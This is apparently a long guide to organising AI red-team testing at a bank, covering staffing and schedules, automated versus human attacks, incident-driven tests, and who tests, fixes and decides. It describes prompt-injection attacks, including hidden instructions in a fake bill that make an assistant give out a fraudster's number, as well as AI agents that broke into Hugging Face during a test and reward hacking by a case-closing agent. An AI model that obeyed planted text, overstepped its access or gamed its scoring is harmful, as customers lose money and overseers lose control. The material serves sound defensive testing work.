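At three tester-weeks each, these tests take 180 tester-weeks a year. A full-time tester works 44 weeks a year, so the bank needs 180 / 44 ≈ 4.1 full-time testers. This excludes testing new systems, retesting changes and responding to incidents. In the previous section, changes to the bank assistant alone took 97 tester-days, or more than 19 tester-weeks.

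Three weeks is also low compared with published figures. Ofcom estimated the cost of a first exercise at a fictional social media service that wants to add a chatbot and is worried about one harm, content that promotes eating disorders. The exercise involves 12 people and takes 143 person-days, or about 29 working weeks of one person's time. Planning takes 43 of those days, running the attacks 55, analysing the results 30 and writing the report 15. The estimate leaves out the cost of fixing problems and the cost of computing, which Ofcom thinks would add little for most services.

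Real exercises vary widely. According to Ofcom, OpenAI had 50 specialists test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, which implies total fees of $50,000 to $200,000. Google's exercises typically last six weeks to three months. The EU's threat-led tests allow at least 12 weeks for the attack alone. All of these are broader than a test of one bank's chatbot, so they are more useful for guarding against low estimates than for setting a budget.

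| Plan for the 30 high-risk and medium-risk systems | Exercises a year | Weeks of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system twice a year, three weeks each | 60 | 180 | 4.1 |
| Every system twice a year, at a quarter of Ofcom's estimate | 60 | 429 | 9.8 |
| Every system twice a year, at Ofcom's full estimate | 60 | 1,716 | 39 |
| High-risk twice a year, three weeks each; medium-risk once a year, one week each | 42 | 90 | 2.0 |

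The bank would need fewer than 39 people, because Ofcom expects costs to fall as a firm repeats its exercises, and a reviewer can reuse the threat model, the scenarios and the test copy. Where the bank falls between four people and ten depends on how much of that earlier work is still usable, and a bank with poor records will be nearer to ten.

Treating medium-risk systems more lightly saves the most tester time. The invented bank gave such a system only four tester-days before release, so three-week reviews twice a year would be out of proportion. But if each review finds half the faults, a fault in a medium-risk system remains undiscovered for 18 months on average with yearly reviews, instead of nine with twice-yearly ones. A one-week review may well find fewer than half, which would make the delay longer.

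A full exercise after a material change can also replace the attack part of the next review if it covered the whole system. The review then takes the tester about eight days instead of 15.

### Why wait six months?

Some people would replace the calendar with programs that attack the system continuously. Their best argument is speed. By the formula in the section on regulation, a half-yearly review that finds 50% of faults leaves a fault undiscovered for nine months on average. Suppose a program attacks every night and has only a 5% chance of finding a particular fault on any one night. The average time is then

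1 day × (1/0.05 − 1/2) = 19.5 days.

A mediocre attack program that runs every night therefore does better than a good tester who comes twice a year, as long as it has some chance of finding the fault. If it never looks for that kind of fault, it will not find it however often it runs. The dispute between nightly and twice-yearly testing is therefore mostly about how many serious faults the program never looks for.

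Automated attacks are cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested a program that generates attacks on the AI agent OpenClaw, at an average cost of no more than $0.10 per successful attack. Its first 500 successes covered all nine categories of risk and all 12 attack strategies in the study. For attacks from the agent's surroundings, which would include a malicious payment description, the program succeeded with a little over 65 of the 108 possible combinations of risk and strategy, compared with more than 95 for attacks that started from the agent's internal state. Some combinations may be missing because the agent resisted them.

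*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs attacks after a person explains the aim in ordinary language. The agent made 7,727 attempts against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, and around 85% of its attacks succeeded. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which makes the tool. They tested a model rather than a complete product and did not compare the agent's choices with those of expert testers.

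The same experiment suggests that automation shifts the work to checking findings. The agent labelled 232 findings as critical. Checking each one for five minutes would take a person more than 19 hours, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said that reviewers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours. Three hours of automated attacks could therefore produce nearly as much as one person can review carefully. Dheekonda and colleagues let a reviewer overrule the automatic verdicts, and acknowledge that AI judges can share the failings of the models they assess.

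### What programs find and what people find

The largest comparison comes from a website where anyone can practise attacking language models. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users eventually solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their attack on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

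This gap is hard to interpret. The researchers, who also work for Dreadnode, had to infer who was using a program and initially classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated. Some of the apparent benefit of automation may therefore come from persistence. People who can write an attack program are also probably better attackers to begin with. But users had more reason to automate the harder challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

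In one attack from the study, a program failed 613 times to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table, then succeeded on the 614th attempt by misspelling the table's name. Few people would have tried that many times. In another, a person extracted a secret in 12 messages by asking the model for the answer to a riddle. Successful manual attacks were usually quick, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, although people had little reason to automate something they could solve in a minute.

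OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in a replica of the 2025 contest in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the humans when it could write only one attack, and substantially better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. A bank cannot use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use, but it can give an ordinary model repeated access to a test copy of the bank's system.

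The 13% is weak evidence of what a bank's own testers could do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, so an average human success rate can understate a skilled tester's ability. Automated methods may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so success per attempt is a poor way to compare the two.

More importantly, the contest told every attacker what harm to cause and where to put the malicious text. In a bank, deciding what to try is a large part of the red team's job. GPT-Red might write an effective payment description that orders a card, but somebody first had to realise that blocking a card could leave a customer stranded abroad. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. They also gave it less training on images, attempts to obtain forbidden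 content and long conversations, such as a customer arguing for a refund over 20 messages.

People have also been good at combining faults. OpenAI describes how specialists at CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found ordinary security flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products. The specialists at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Someone who tested only the software or only the model would probably have dismissed each part.

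Studies of hacking against targets other than AI systems support the same conclusion. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent that cost $18.21 an hour reported a minor flaw in one device and moved on, missing a much more serious one in the same device. The best human testers more often used a first success to get further in. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested several models repeatedly against one target. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of its runs but never reused a password from one service on another. GPT-4o-mini fully broke in on 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. A bank that wants to find many kinds of fault might therefore prefer the model with the lower success rate, or run both.

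Newer models have probably overcome some of these weaknesses. People often complained that automated attacks lacked variety, and OpenAI once wrote that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work. Wallace and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained an attacker against a single model, and reduced it by training against many. Somebody will probably still have to decide which harms matter to a particular bank after these weaknesses are gone.

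### Dividing the work

*Control 2.20* combines the two approaches according to who uses the system. Agents that a team shares get a red-team exercise every quarter, and customer-facing agents get continuous testing between yearly outside assessments. Mulla and colleagues recommend dividing the work within an exercise as the bank's testers did before release, with people supplying ideas and a program trying variations on them.

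The invented bank could do both. Every night, a program makes 200 attacks on the test copy of each high-risk system, and once a week it does the same for each medium-risk system. Before each run, it checks that the copy's configuration code matches the live system's, because otherwise it might test an old version for months. One tester maintains the program and checks its results. On most nights the program makes 2,400 attacks. If the AI judge wrongly reports success in 0.5% of them, the tester has 12 false alarms to dismiss, which takes about an hour at five minutes each.

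The tester repeats a surprising result before contacting the developers, because one poor test run does not prove that a system has become weaker. Srivastava and colleagues note that an attack success rate applies to a particular session and may not be reproducible.

People still review each high-risk system every six months and each medium-risk one every year. They leave simple variations to the program. They spend their time on long conversations, languages customers have started using, harms from the complaint records, and attacks that combine software faults with weaknesses in the model. The reviews take 90 tester-weeks and the nightly testing takes 44, so the bank needs about three full-time testers instead of the four the uniform schedule required. A bank in India would have to satisfy its supervisor that weekly automated attacks are enough for medium-risk systems between yearly reviews.

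For each fault that people find, the tester should record whether the nightly program could have found it. If a new set of prompts would have been enough, someone should add them to the program. If reviewers keep finding serious faults that the program could not have found, reviewing every six months is worth the expense. After three reviews without such a fault, the bank might try an interval of nine months, but cautiously, because all three reviews could have missed a fault that was there all along. If each review has an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight.

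## Testing on demand after new threats and incidents elsewhere

If a bank reviews its assistant every six months and a new threat appears at a random time, the next review will be three months away on average. Criminals may need only days to attack. The Financial Stability Board notes that some advanced models can find and exploit software flaws by themselves, which greatly shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. A program that attacks the assistant every night helps only if someone has added the new method to it.

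A bespoke engagement lets the red team test for a threat in the week it appears, if a tester is free.

An incident at another firm is also better evidence than an imagined scenario, because someone has tried the attack and a comparable firm's controls have failed to stop it. Many banks rent models from the same few suppliers. The Board worries that this could make firms behave alike in a market crisis. Sharing suppliers also means that text which steers one bank's assistant may well steer another's.

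### What should set off a test

The Board's draft of June 2026 advises firms to watch for developments outside their own walls, because these can reveal risks that internal checks have not yet detected. It suggests following new AI capabilities, talking regularly to peers, suppliers, academics and authorities, and joining forums where firms share lessons or test together. Someone should then have the routine job of combining this information and flagging what needs review. (The Bank of Japan announced the publication of the Board's final report on 16 October 2026.)

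The draft stops at review. For a red team, the useful next step is to decide which news deserves a test.

| Trigger | Where the team hears of it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A newly published attack | Research papers, suppliers' security notices | Trying only the wording in the paper |
| An incident at a peer or supplier | Information-sharing bodies such as FS-ISAC, supervisors, the supplier, the press | Taking the headline for the cause |
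| The firm's own near miss | Complaints, logs of blocked messages, staff who approve the system's actions | Closing the case because nobody lost money |
| A request from the board, internal audit or a regulator | Meetings, audit reports, letters | Accepting a question that no test could answer |

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose a payment description triggers a card order, and an employee reviews and stops the order only because its fraud score is high. The customer notices nothing, but the filter and the model have both failed, and the next order might score too low to be reviewed. The Board advises firms to reassess their controls after relevant near misses and to look for the root cause after an incident.

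Near misses at other firms are harder to learn about because they don't lead to customer complaints or news reports. An information-sharing body helps because a bank may tell fellow members what it would never tell the public. The RBI committee in India also wants stronger incident reporting and more sharing of lessons across the sector, and its report includes a sample form for AI incidents. The most useful entries on such a form for another bank's red team would be how the harmful text got in, what the system then did, and which control should have prevented it.

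### From a report to a tested answer

The tester first checks the report, which should take a morning. They find out who is making the claim, how they know, and how the attack worked. If nobody can explain how it worked, waiting for details is usually better than guessing. An exception is an attack that would take less time to test than the report would take to check, such as the two-cent transfer at bunq.

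The tester then searches the AI inventory for systems with the conditions that made the attack possible, such as reading text from strangers, because a search for the affected product's name may find nothing. According to the Board, some banks that use the same agent in several places record its known risks once, for the agent itself, so one search should find every place that uses it. The Board also warns of "shadow AI", tools that employees adopt without authorisation. No inventory lists these, so the tester should ask a few departments directly.

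The team then writes a single question that a test can answer. "Are we safe from prompt injection?" is too broad and would occupy a team for a year. A good question specifies an attacker, a way in, a system and a harm, and two people looking at the same log would agree on the answer.

The exercise itself should last no more than about five days. If it needs longer, it should be planned with the other long exercises. While it runs, the tester may advise an interim limit, such as switching off a tool, lowering a cap or having staff approve each action. A limit that causes little disruption and that the owner can reverse in minutes is worth imposing before the results arrive. A more disruptive one should usually wait for the first successful attack. Every limit needs an end date, because otherwise people forget why it exists and are reluctant to remove it.

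Finally, the attacks go into the regression suite, and the owner reconsiders the system's risk tier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) calls the agents "rogue" and reports that some of its unnamed sources fear such agents could undermine global financial stability.

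This incident gives a bank little reason to retest a customer assistant that answers questions about fees, because that assistant is very different from an agent instructed to hack something. It matters more to a bank that runs several agents and assumes they cannot influence each other. The Board warns that agents may interact in unforeseen ways even when they are not colluding.

Suppose one agent reads invoices, another schedules payments, and both can write comments in the same ticket system. A comment from the first might make the second skip an approval. To check, a tester works in an isolated copy of the system, writes 50 comments in the first agent's name that try to cause this, and sees whether any payment goes out unapproved. The test would take two or three days, and the likely remedy is simply to make the payment service ignore comments and check the approval record itself.

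Another exercise could examine how the bank scores its agents. The Board's list of risks includes reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to improve its score without doing its job. If a debt-collection agent scores better for closing cases, testers could give a copy of it permission to edit the case records and see whether it closes cases in which the debt is still unpaid. A bank that uses files from Hugging Face should also list them and ask the platform whether anyone could have altered them, which doesn't require a simulated attack.

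The banking press soon picked up the incident. In *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms*, Crosman (2026) warned that banks need to defend themselves as agents become faster, more collaborative and more creative. According to Anand and colleagues, three US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, have also been asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank that had run the ticket-system exercise could cite its results in reply.

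### The hack of South Korean banks

In the second case, a hacker used AI tools to break into several South Korean financial firms between late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 customers were affected, with names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits exposed. KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, involving the data of roughly 100,000 people.

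That total comes from *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), an interview with Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike. His team traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions, which are unusually direct evidence. The attacker used large language models and ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI tool for penetration testing. These tools found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input so that the site runs them. Meyers said that AI had enabled everything this fairly unskilled attacker did.

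At several firms, attackers got in through a supporting system for employees or loan brokers. Meyers pointed out that testing only the central banking system would have left these supporting systems exposed.

Much of the early news was about the suspect. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) described a 26-year-old, probably in China, who had used a Chinese AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that CrowdStrike could not confirm who the person was. The age came from a CV that the attacker had asked an AI tool to write, and Lee adds that the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. Lee also reports that the Claude Code sessions ran two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. A bank that responded to the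 headline by checking whether Claude refuses to help hackers would have tested the wrong model and left its own websites untested.

In this case, a search of the AI inventory might return nothing, because a loan-broker website might not contain any AI. The bank's penetration testers should therefore lead, and the AI red team can supply the attacking agent. The testers would start with a list of every site that outsiders can reach and the date of its last security test. They might then test whether someone with no hacking experience can use a publicly available AI tool to read a customer's loan record through the broker website within two days. For realism, the attacker could be a volunteer from the marketing department, working on an isolated copy of the site.

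The AI red team's own question is whether the bank's assistant reads data from the broker system, because a hacker who can write to that database could plant instructions there for the assistant to read later.

At least five lenders were affected in about a week, according to Lee. A bank that heard within a day how the first break-in worked might have had time to take its own broker website offline. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, too late to give any of the five that chance.

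The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the early response was inadequate, even in some very basic areas. His agency is considering looser network separation rules, which keep banks' internal systems apart from outside networks, so that banks can use external AI services to find weaknesses sooner. Each new connection would need testing. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five major commercial banks, and the banks promised to spend more on AI-powered security. Meyers urged them to fix their basic weaknesses as well. His company sells security, but the advice fits his investigators' findings. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, which would limit the damage from an attack that no test had anticipated.

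### The bank assistant and the uploaded document

Suppose a newspaper reports one morning that a rival bank's assistant "leaked customer data" after someone uploaded a document. A tester reaches the rival's security staff through an information-sharing body before lunch and learns that no data leaked. A fraudster had emailed customers a fake electricity bill containing instructions in white text on a white background. When customers uploaded the bill to ask whether it was genuine, the assistant followed the hidden instructions and told them to ring the fraudster's number.

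The tester at the invented bank searches the inventory for systems that read text written by outsiders. A search for "upload" would miss the bank's assistant, which does not accept uploads, but the last review recorded that customers paste in letters from debt collectors. Copying the text of a bill can copy the white text too, and few people reread two pages before sending them. Of the bank's 60 systems, 11 read text written by outsiders, and four of these can take an action or influence a decision.

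| System | Text from outsiders | What it can do | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank assistant | Letters that customers paste in | Advise customers, order cards, refund fees | Five-day exercise now |
| Invoice agent | Suppliers' bills | Schedule payments | Staff approve every payment until a test next week |
| Mortgage document reader | Payslips | Fill in six numbers, which staff compare with the payslip | One-day test next month |
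| Letter sorter | Scanned post | Choose a department | Ten new letters in the weekly automated attacks |

For the assistant, the tester leaves out card orders, because the customer already has to press a button to place one, and refunds, because they go to the customer's own account and would not help the fraudster. The tester still has to find out whether a stranger's letter can make the assistant present the stranger's phone number as the bank's own when a customer pastes in the letter and asks what it means.

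The tester also advises the owner to reject messages longer than 2,000 characters until Friday evening. About 150 customers a day will have to ring the bank about their letters instead. That inconvenience is tolerable for a week because the fraudster may already be writing to this bank's customers.

| Day | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Check the report, search the inventory, agree the question and the limit | One question, one limit with an end date |
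| Tuesday | Write 60 different letters by hand and try them on the test copy | Two make the assistant show the false number |
| Wednesday | Have a program write 600 variations of the two | 84 succeed, mostly with the instruction below the signature |
| Thursday | Developers add a filter that removes any phone number not on the bank's list; try 600 new letters | No false number, but nine replies give the fraudster's web address |
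| Friday | Extend the filter to web and email addresses; try 600 more letters; write the report | No success; the owner lifts the limit |

Even if all 60 letters had failed on Tuesday, the tester should have continued with automated attacks on Wednesday, because an attack that succeeds once in 200 letters would fail in all 60 about 74% of the time.

Friday's clean result also has a weakness, because the bank's pass mark for this harm is no success in 600 independent attempts, and 600 letters that a program wrote from a few originals are far from independent. The filter is better evidence, because a developer can read its code and confirm that it removes every number, web address and email address that is not on the list. The filter will not stop a letter from making the assistant give bad advice in plain words, such as telling the customer to pay a false bill. The tester adds that separate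 problem to the next scheduled review.

All 60 handwritten letters go into the regression suite, including the 58 that failed, and the two that worked also go into the nightly program. Once the filter is live, the tester tells the rival and the information-sharing body that the attack works through pasted text as well as uploaded files. Another bank may have decided that the incident did not concern it because its assistant takes no uploads.

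### When the news sets the timetable

A red team that investigates every alarming story will not finish its planned reviews. Journalists choose stories that are new or frightening, and executives ask about what they have just read. An ordinary fault in a system that gets no press coverage can then remain unfixed for another six months.

The Korean case supports this complaint. The attacker got in through ordinary weaknesses in supporting systems, which a routine test could well have found, although AI was the striking part of the story. A bank that cancelled a planned test of its broker website so that it could study swarms of agents would have made itself less safe.

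The complaint is a reason to limit on-demand work but not to stop it, since scheduled tests would not have helped the customers with the fake electricity bill. The team could accept a request only if someone can describe how the attack works, the bank has a system exposed to it, no recent test has answered the question, and the answer could change what the bank does within a month.

| Request | Answer | Reason |
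|---|---|---|
| A director asks whether "agent swarms" could attack the bank | Not in this form | The team offers the ticket-system question instead |
| A security vendor announces a new attack but withholds the details | Not yet | Nobody can reproduce it; look again when details appear |
| A paper describes a new way to make models write abusive poems | No exercise | Add the prompts to the nightly program |
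| A regulator asks whether the bank uses Chinese-developed models | No exercise | The inventory should contain the answer |
| Staff stop a card order that a payment description triggered | Yes | A control nearly failed on a live system |

A bank can hardly refuse a regulator, but the team can usually agree with the official who asked on a narrower question. When the team refuses anyone else's request, it does so in writing, giving the reason and what would change the answer. This discourages people from asking again through somebody more senior.

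How much time to reserve depends on how unevenly requests arrive. Suppose the team accepts two requests a quarter on average, each takes one tester-week, and they arrive independently. The number in a quarter then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* requests is e⁻²2ᵏ/*k*!.

| Tester-weeks reserved each quarter | Chance that requests exceed the reserve |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32% |
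| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 5% |

A team that reserves only enough time for average demand will run out in about one quarter in three. Reserving four weeks a quarter takes 16 tester-weeks a year, a little over a third of one person's time, and on average half of it goes unused. Real requests come in clusters because attackers copy successful attacks, so the chance of running out is higher than the table shows.

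The tester can spend the unused half on work that is easy to drop at an hour's notice, such as adding attacks to the nightly program or checking inventory entries. Long reviews are a poor choice because an interruption in the second week wastes much of the first week's work.

When the reserve runs out, a new request has to displace a specific scheduled review, and the requester should be told which one. The team might allow a review to be postponed by up to four weeks, but never twice in a row. Without such a rule, the same low-profile system could have its review postponed every time.

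After a year, the team can compare on-demand exercises with planned reviews. Suppose eight exercises found three serious faults in eight tester-weeks, or one every 2.7 weeks, while the reviews found 18 in 90 tester-weeks, or one every five. Extra exercises from a larger reserve would probably find less than the first eight did, because the team had already accepted the most promising requests. The next review might also have caught some of the three faults. If it was due in two months, finding such a fault early spared the bank two months of exposure, which could still be worth a great deal if a fraudster was already sending out the bills.

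## Who tests, who fixes and who decides

After the five-day exercise on pasted letters, a fake bill might still lead the bank assistant to tell a customer to pay. Testing for that flaw, fixing it and deciding whether the assistant stays in use in the meantime are three jobs. If one manager controls all three, the person with the most to gain from keeping the product live also judges its faults. Most experts would separate the jobs, but they disagree about how independent of the developers the testers should be.

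### Where the red team belongs

Testers learn fastest when they work inside the development team. They can ask the person who wrote the reply filter how it works, get past it and check the repair, all in one day. They also hear about changes that nobody thought worth reporting. But their manager has promised a launch date, sets their pay and can declare an awkward attack out of scope.

The Financial Stability Board rejects this arrangement. Its draft calls it "essential" that testing, like audit and risk management, be independent of development teams and functionally separate from them, and that the people who do this work have enough authority and skill to challenge others. The draft also notes that red teams often collaborate with developers. Developers can explain the system and build the test copy without compromising the separation, provided they don't choose the attacks, edit the report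 or manage the people who write it.

US regulators are more flexible. Their 2026 guidance on models puts more weight on the quality and effectiveness of a review than on strict organisational independence, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a bank's assistant, though the bank can still choose to follow the principle.

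Whether testers are more useful inside or outside the development team depends partly on how many findings managers suppress. Suppose testers inside the team would find 70% of serious faults, and testers elsewhere, who know the system less well, would find 40%. The insiders would still report more serious faults unless their managers suppressed more than 43% of what they found, since 0.7 × 0.57 ≈ 0.4. Few managers would suppress that many, but the findings they suppressed would most likely be the ones that would delay a launch. A better solution is to keep the testers independent and give them what the insiders have, including the source code, the instructions and an hour of a developer's time each day.

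Sinha and colleagues, who want to merge AI and cyber red teams, make the best case for giving the work to cybersecurity. Security staff already have permission to attack the firm's systems, tools for doing so, and people on call if something breaks. Attackers also get into AI products through ordinary software faults. The consultancy Milliman reports that in February 2026 an autonomous AI agent took over McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours through a simple SQL injection, the technique used against the South Korean banks. The attack exposed 46.5 million chat messages and 95 sets of system instructions.

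*AI security testing*, from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, also recommends combining the two kinds of testing. It advises testers to bypass the model and send made-up tool requests to the service that checks them, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions will not stop an injected command.

Security specialists, however, may overlook harms that involve no intruder. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teams have mainly considered harm to organisations, and they recommend consulting psychologists, for example, when a system might harm its users' mental health. If a system gave a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, many security testers would treat the error as a customer-service problem. The security department may also have bought the filters that the red team has to defeat, which would give it a reason to hope the attacks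 fail.

The risk function has no product launch or filters of its own to defend. It sees every department's systems, so it can notice when the mortgage department rates a system as medium risk and the cards department would rate it high. Its head can usually reach the board. But risk staff mostly review documents, so a tester who works among them may wait two weeks for access that a security tester already has.

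Outside testers don't depend on anyone in the bank for promotion, and they have seen how other firms' systems fail. EthicAI, a British company that sells AI assurance, told the Financial Stability Board that an independent assessor has a perspective that neither vendors nor financial firms have. That is true, but outsiders who want another contract have a reason to be lenient. Arranging their access also takes weeks, and they take much of what they learned with them when they leave.

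The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outside assessors examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions, sometimes by repeating them. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods. A bank could buy both to check its red team's work. The assessors might spend two days rerunning a sample of attacks from the log and three weeks trying new ones. The rerun would expose careless testing, and the new attacks might reveal faults that even a careful red team hadn't thought to look for.

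The invented bank's three or so full-time testers probably fit best in the cybersecurity department. They would share its tools and access, but the chief risk officer would set their scope and pay, and the head of security could not change a severity rating or shorten a report. Outside testers would attack the high-tier systems once a year. A hospital could give the chief risk officer's role to whoever oversees patient safety.

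A firm too small for any of this can still avoid the worst conflict of interest. *Control 2.20* (*Adversarial Testing and Red Team Framework*) bars an agent's main developer or owner from acting as its red-team tester unless someone else co-signs the work. It bases this rule partly on the 2011 US guidance, which is no longer in force, but the rule is sensible and requires almost no extra resources.

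### What firms have published about their own teams

Few banks or insurers seem to have publicly described their AI red teams under their own names, so it is hard to tell which arrangement is most common. The most promising material is a toolkit that the 24 members of Singapore's MindForge consortium published in March 2026. It includes a 26-page handbook for executives and a 173-page one for practitioners, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*. It also includes case studies from DBS and other firms. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes these as accounts of how firms have put AI governance and risk management into practice, a much wider subject than red teaming.

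DBS, HSBC, JP Morgan, OCBC and UOB also helped to write the *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking*, published by Singapore's banking association (ABS), which covers the controls that a red team tries to get past. Accounts of actual attacks tend to involve outside testers, as at bunq. Milliman reports on an exercise in which a security company, DeepKeep, attacked an internally developed agent and got past a guardrail.

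Banks have a good reason to keep their test attacks secret, but that reason doesn't apply to how they organise the testing. A bank could publish how many testers it has, whom they report to and how many releases they delayed last year without helping criminals.

### What the owner and the testers owe each other

Sinha and colleagues found that none of the 99 papers on AI red teams in a review they cite reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the host (the organisation whose system they attack) agree on goals and limits. Cyber red teams write these into rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues set out each side's obligations to the other, and the last column below applies them to the bank assistant, whose owner acts as the host.

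| The host's duties | The red team's duties | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope, the attackers to imitate, the desired outcomes and the kind of report that would help with repairs | Use experience to improve the rules, then follow them and put the host's goals first | Owner and testers sign the test plan |
| Give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection | Act in good faith and stay within the limits | A letter names the testers and the 20 live accounts they may use |
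| Have a disclosure policy, and allow publication after a grace period | Report faults as the policy requires | Other banks hear about the pasted-letter attack once the filter is live |
| Settle who coordinates disclosure, and keep the team informed | Coordinate it if asked; otherwise consider following up | Security staff contact the model's supplier and pass on its answer |

Legal protection matters most to outside testers, since a bank is unlikely to sue its own employees. Employees need assurance that an embarrassing finding will not affect their pay or their next job. The chief risk officer can give that assurance only if the system's owner has no say in the testers' appraisals.

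### Who does what on each occasion

The table shows one workable way to divide responsibilities for a high-tier system. "Works" marks those who carry out a task, "decides" marks those who make the final decision on it, and "told" marks those who must be informed.

| | Before release | After a material change | At set intervals | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Works: describes the system, arranges repairs | Works: reports the change before making it | Works: arranges repairs. Told: the four-week window, but not the day | Decides: temporary limits |
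| Developers | Work: build the test copy, repair faults | Work: record the new configuration, repair faults | Work: stand by to switch off tools, repair faults | Work: repair faults within days |
| Red team | Works: attacks, rates findings, retests | Decides: any testing beyond the minimum. Works: tests | Works: attacks, checks old repairs | Decides: which requests to accept. Works: tests |
| Model validation | Works: checks the fraud score | Works if the fraud score changes; otherwise told | Works: compares the fraud score with actual fraud | Told: result |
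| Security | Works: tests the surrounding software | Works if tools or permissions change; otherwise told | Works: watches for the attack. Told: one senior person, if the test is secret | Works: checks the report; leads if no AI is involved |
| Legal and compliance | Works: checks permission to test and duties to customers | Told: any new purpose, data or group of users | Told: possible breaches of the law | Told: the same day, in case the bank must notify anyone |
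| Senior risk committee | Decides: release | Decides: release after a full exercise. Told: smaller changes | Decides: risk tier, renewal of risk acceptances | Decides: limits the owner has refused. Told: result |
| Internal audit | Told: report and decision | Told: quarterly list of changes and tests | Told: overdue reviews and repairs | Told: result and requests refused |

Internal audit only receives information here, because auditors could not impartially judge a test they had helped to run. They choose for themselves which tests to examine. For a medium-tier system, the head of the department could take the committee's place, provided someone outside that department had set the tier.

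*Control 2.20* assigns one security architect to maintain the library of attacks and another to carry them out. A governance lead oversees repairs, and a model risk manager provides independent challenge. A large bank might want this many specialists, but in a small one, passing work between them would probably take longer than the tests.

### One finding, from discovery to audit

In the November review, a tester pastes 200 fake bills into the test copy of the bank assistant and asks whether to pay them. The assistant says yes to 30 of them (15%). On 24 November, the tester records a finding that includes the bills, the replies and the configuration code.

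The tester rates this fault high on the severity scale the bank agreed on in advance. A fault is critical if a stranger can make the assistant act without the customer's agreement, high if a criminal can profit from the customer's trust in the assistant, medium if the assistant's mistakes can cost a customer money, and low if they only annoy the customer.

Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an AI weakness with no known fix as a class, and recording each form it takes in practice as a separate vulnerability. The bank therefore files the fake bills alongside the two-cent payment description under the class "the assistant obeys text written by outsiders", which stays open even after one entry is fixed.

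The developers have seven days to fix or contain a high-severity fault. They cannot make a language model reliably recognise fraud, so they change the app. It now prints a fixed notice under every reply about a pasted letter, saying that the bank cannot tell whether a bill is genuine and that the customer should ring the company on a number from the company's own website. The developers also instruct the assistant not to advise anyone to pay. The tester then tries 600 new bills. The notice appears every time, but the assistant still recommends payment 12 times (2%).

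The retail department asks for the rating to drop to low. About 150 customers a day paste in long letters. If one letter in 100 is fraudulent, customers will paste in about 135 fake bills in 90 days, and the assistant will give the wrong advice on fewer than three. At €400 a bill, customers would lose about €1,100, even if they all ignored the notice.

The tester disagrees because nine of the 12 failures came from a single layout, a debt collector's final demand, which worked in nine of 20 attempts. A fraudster can open an account, practise until he finds that layout and then use only that one. The same 135 letters would then mislead about 61 customers and cost them roughly €24,000. Both sides have calculated correctly and disagree only about whether the attacker will learn which layout works. The bank should assume he will, because practising is free.

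People who own neither the product nor the test should settle such a dispute. IBM, which sells AI governance products, describes a council that rules on disputes about how material a use is. Its members are managers from model risk, compliance, information security and the business. The invented bank sends disputes over severity to its senior risk committee, which has a similar membership. Each side submits one page, and the higher rating stands until the committee decides, so nobody gains by delaying. Sinha and colleagues expect a red team to argue fairly for the risk it has found, so the tester's page gives the 2% as well as the 45%. On 4 December the committee upholds the high rating.

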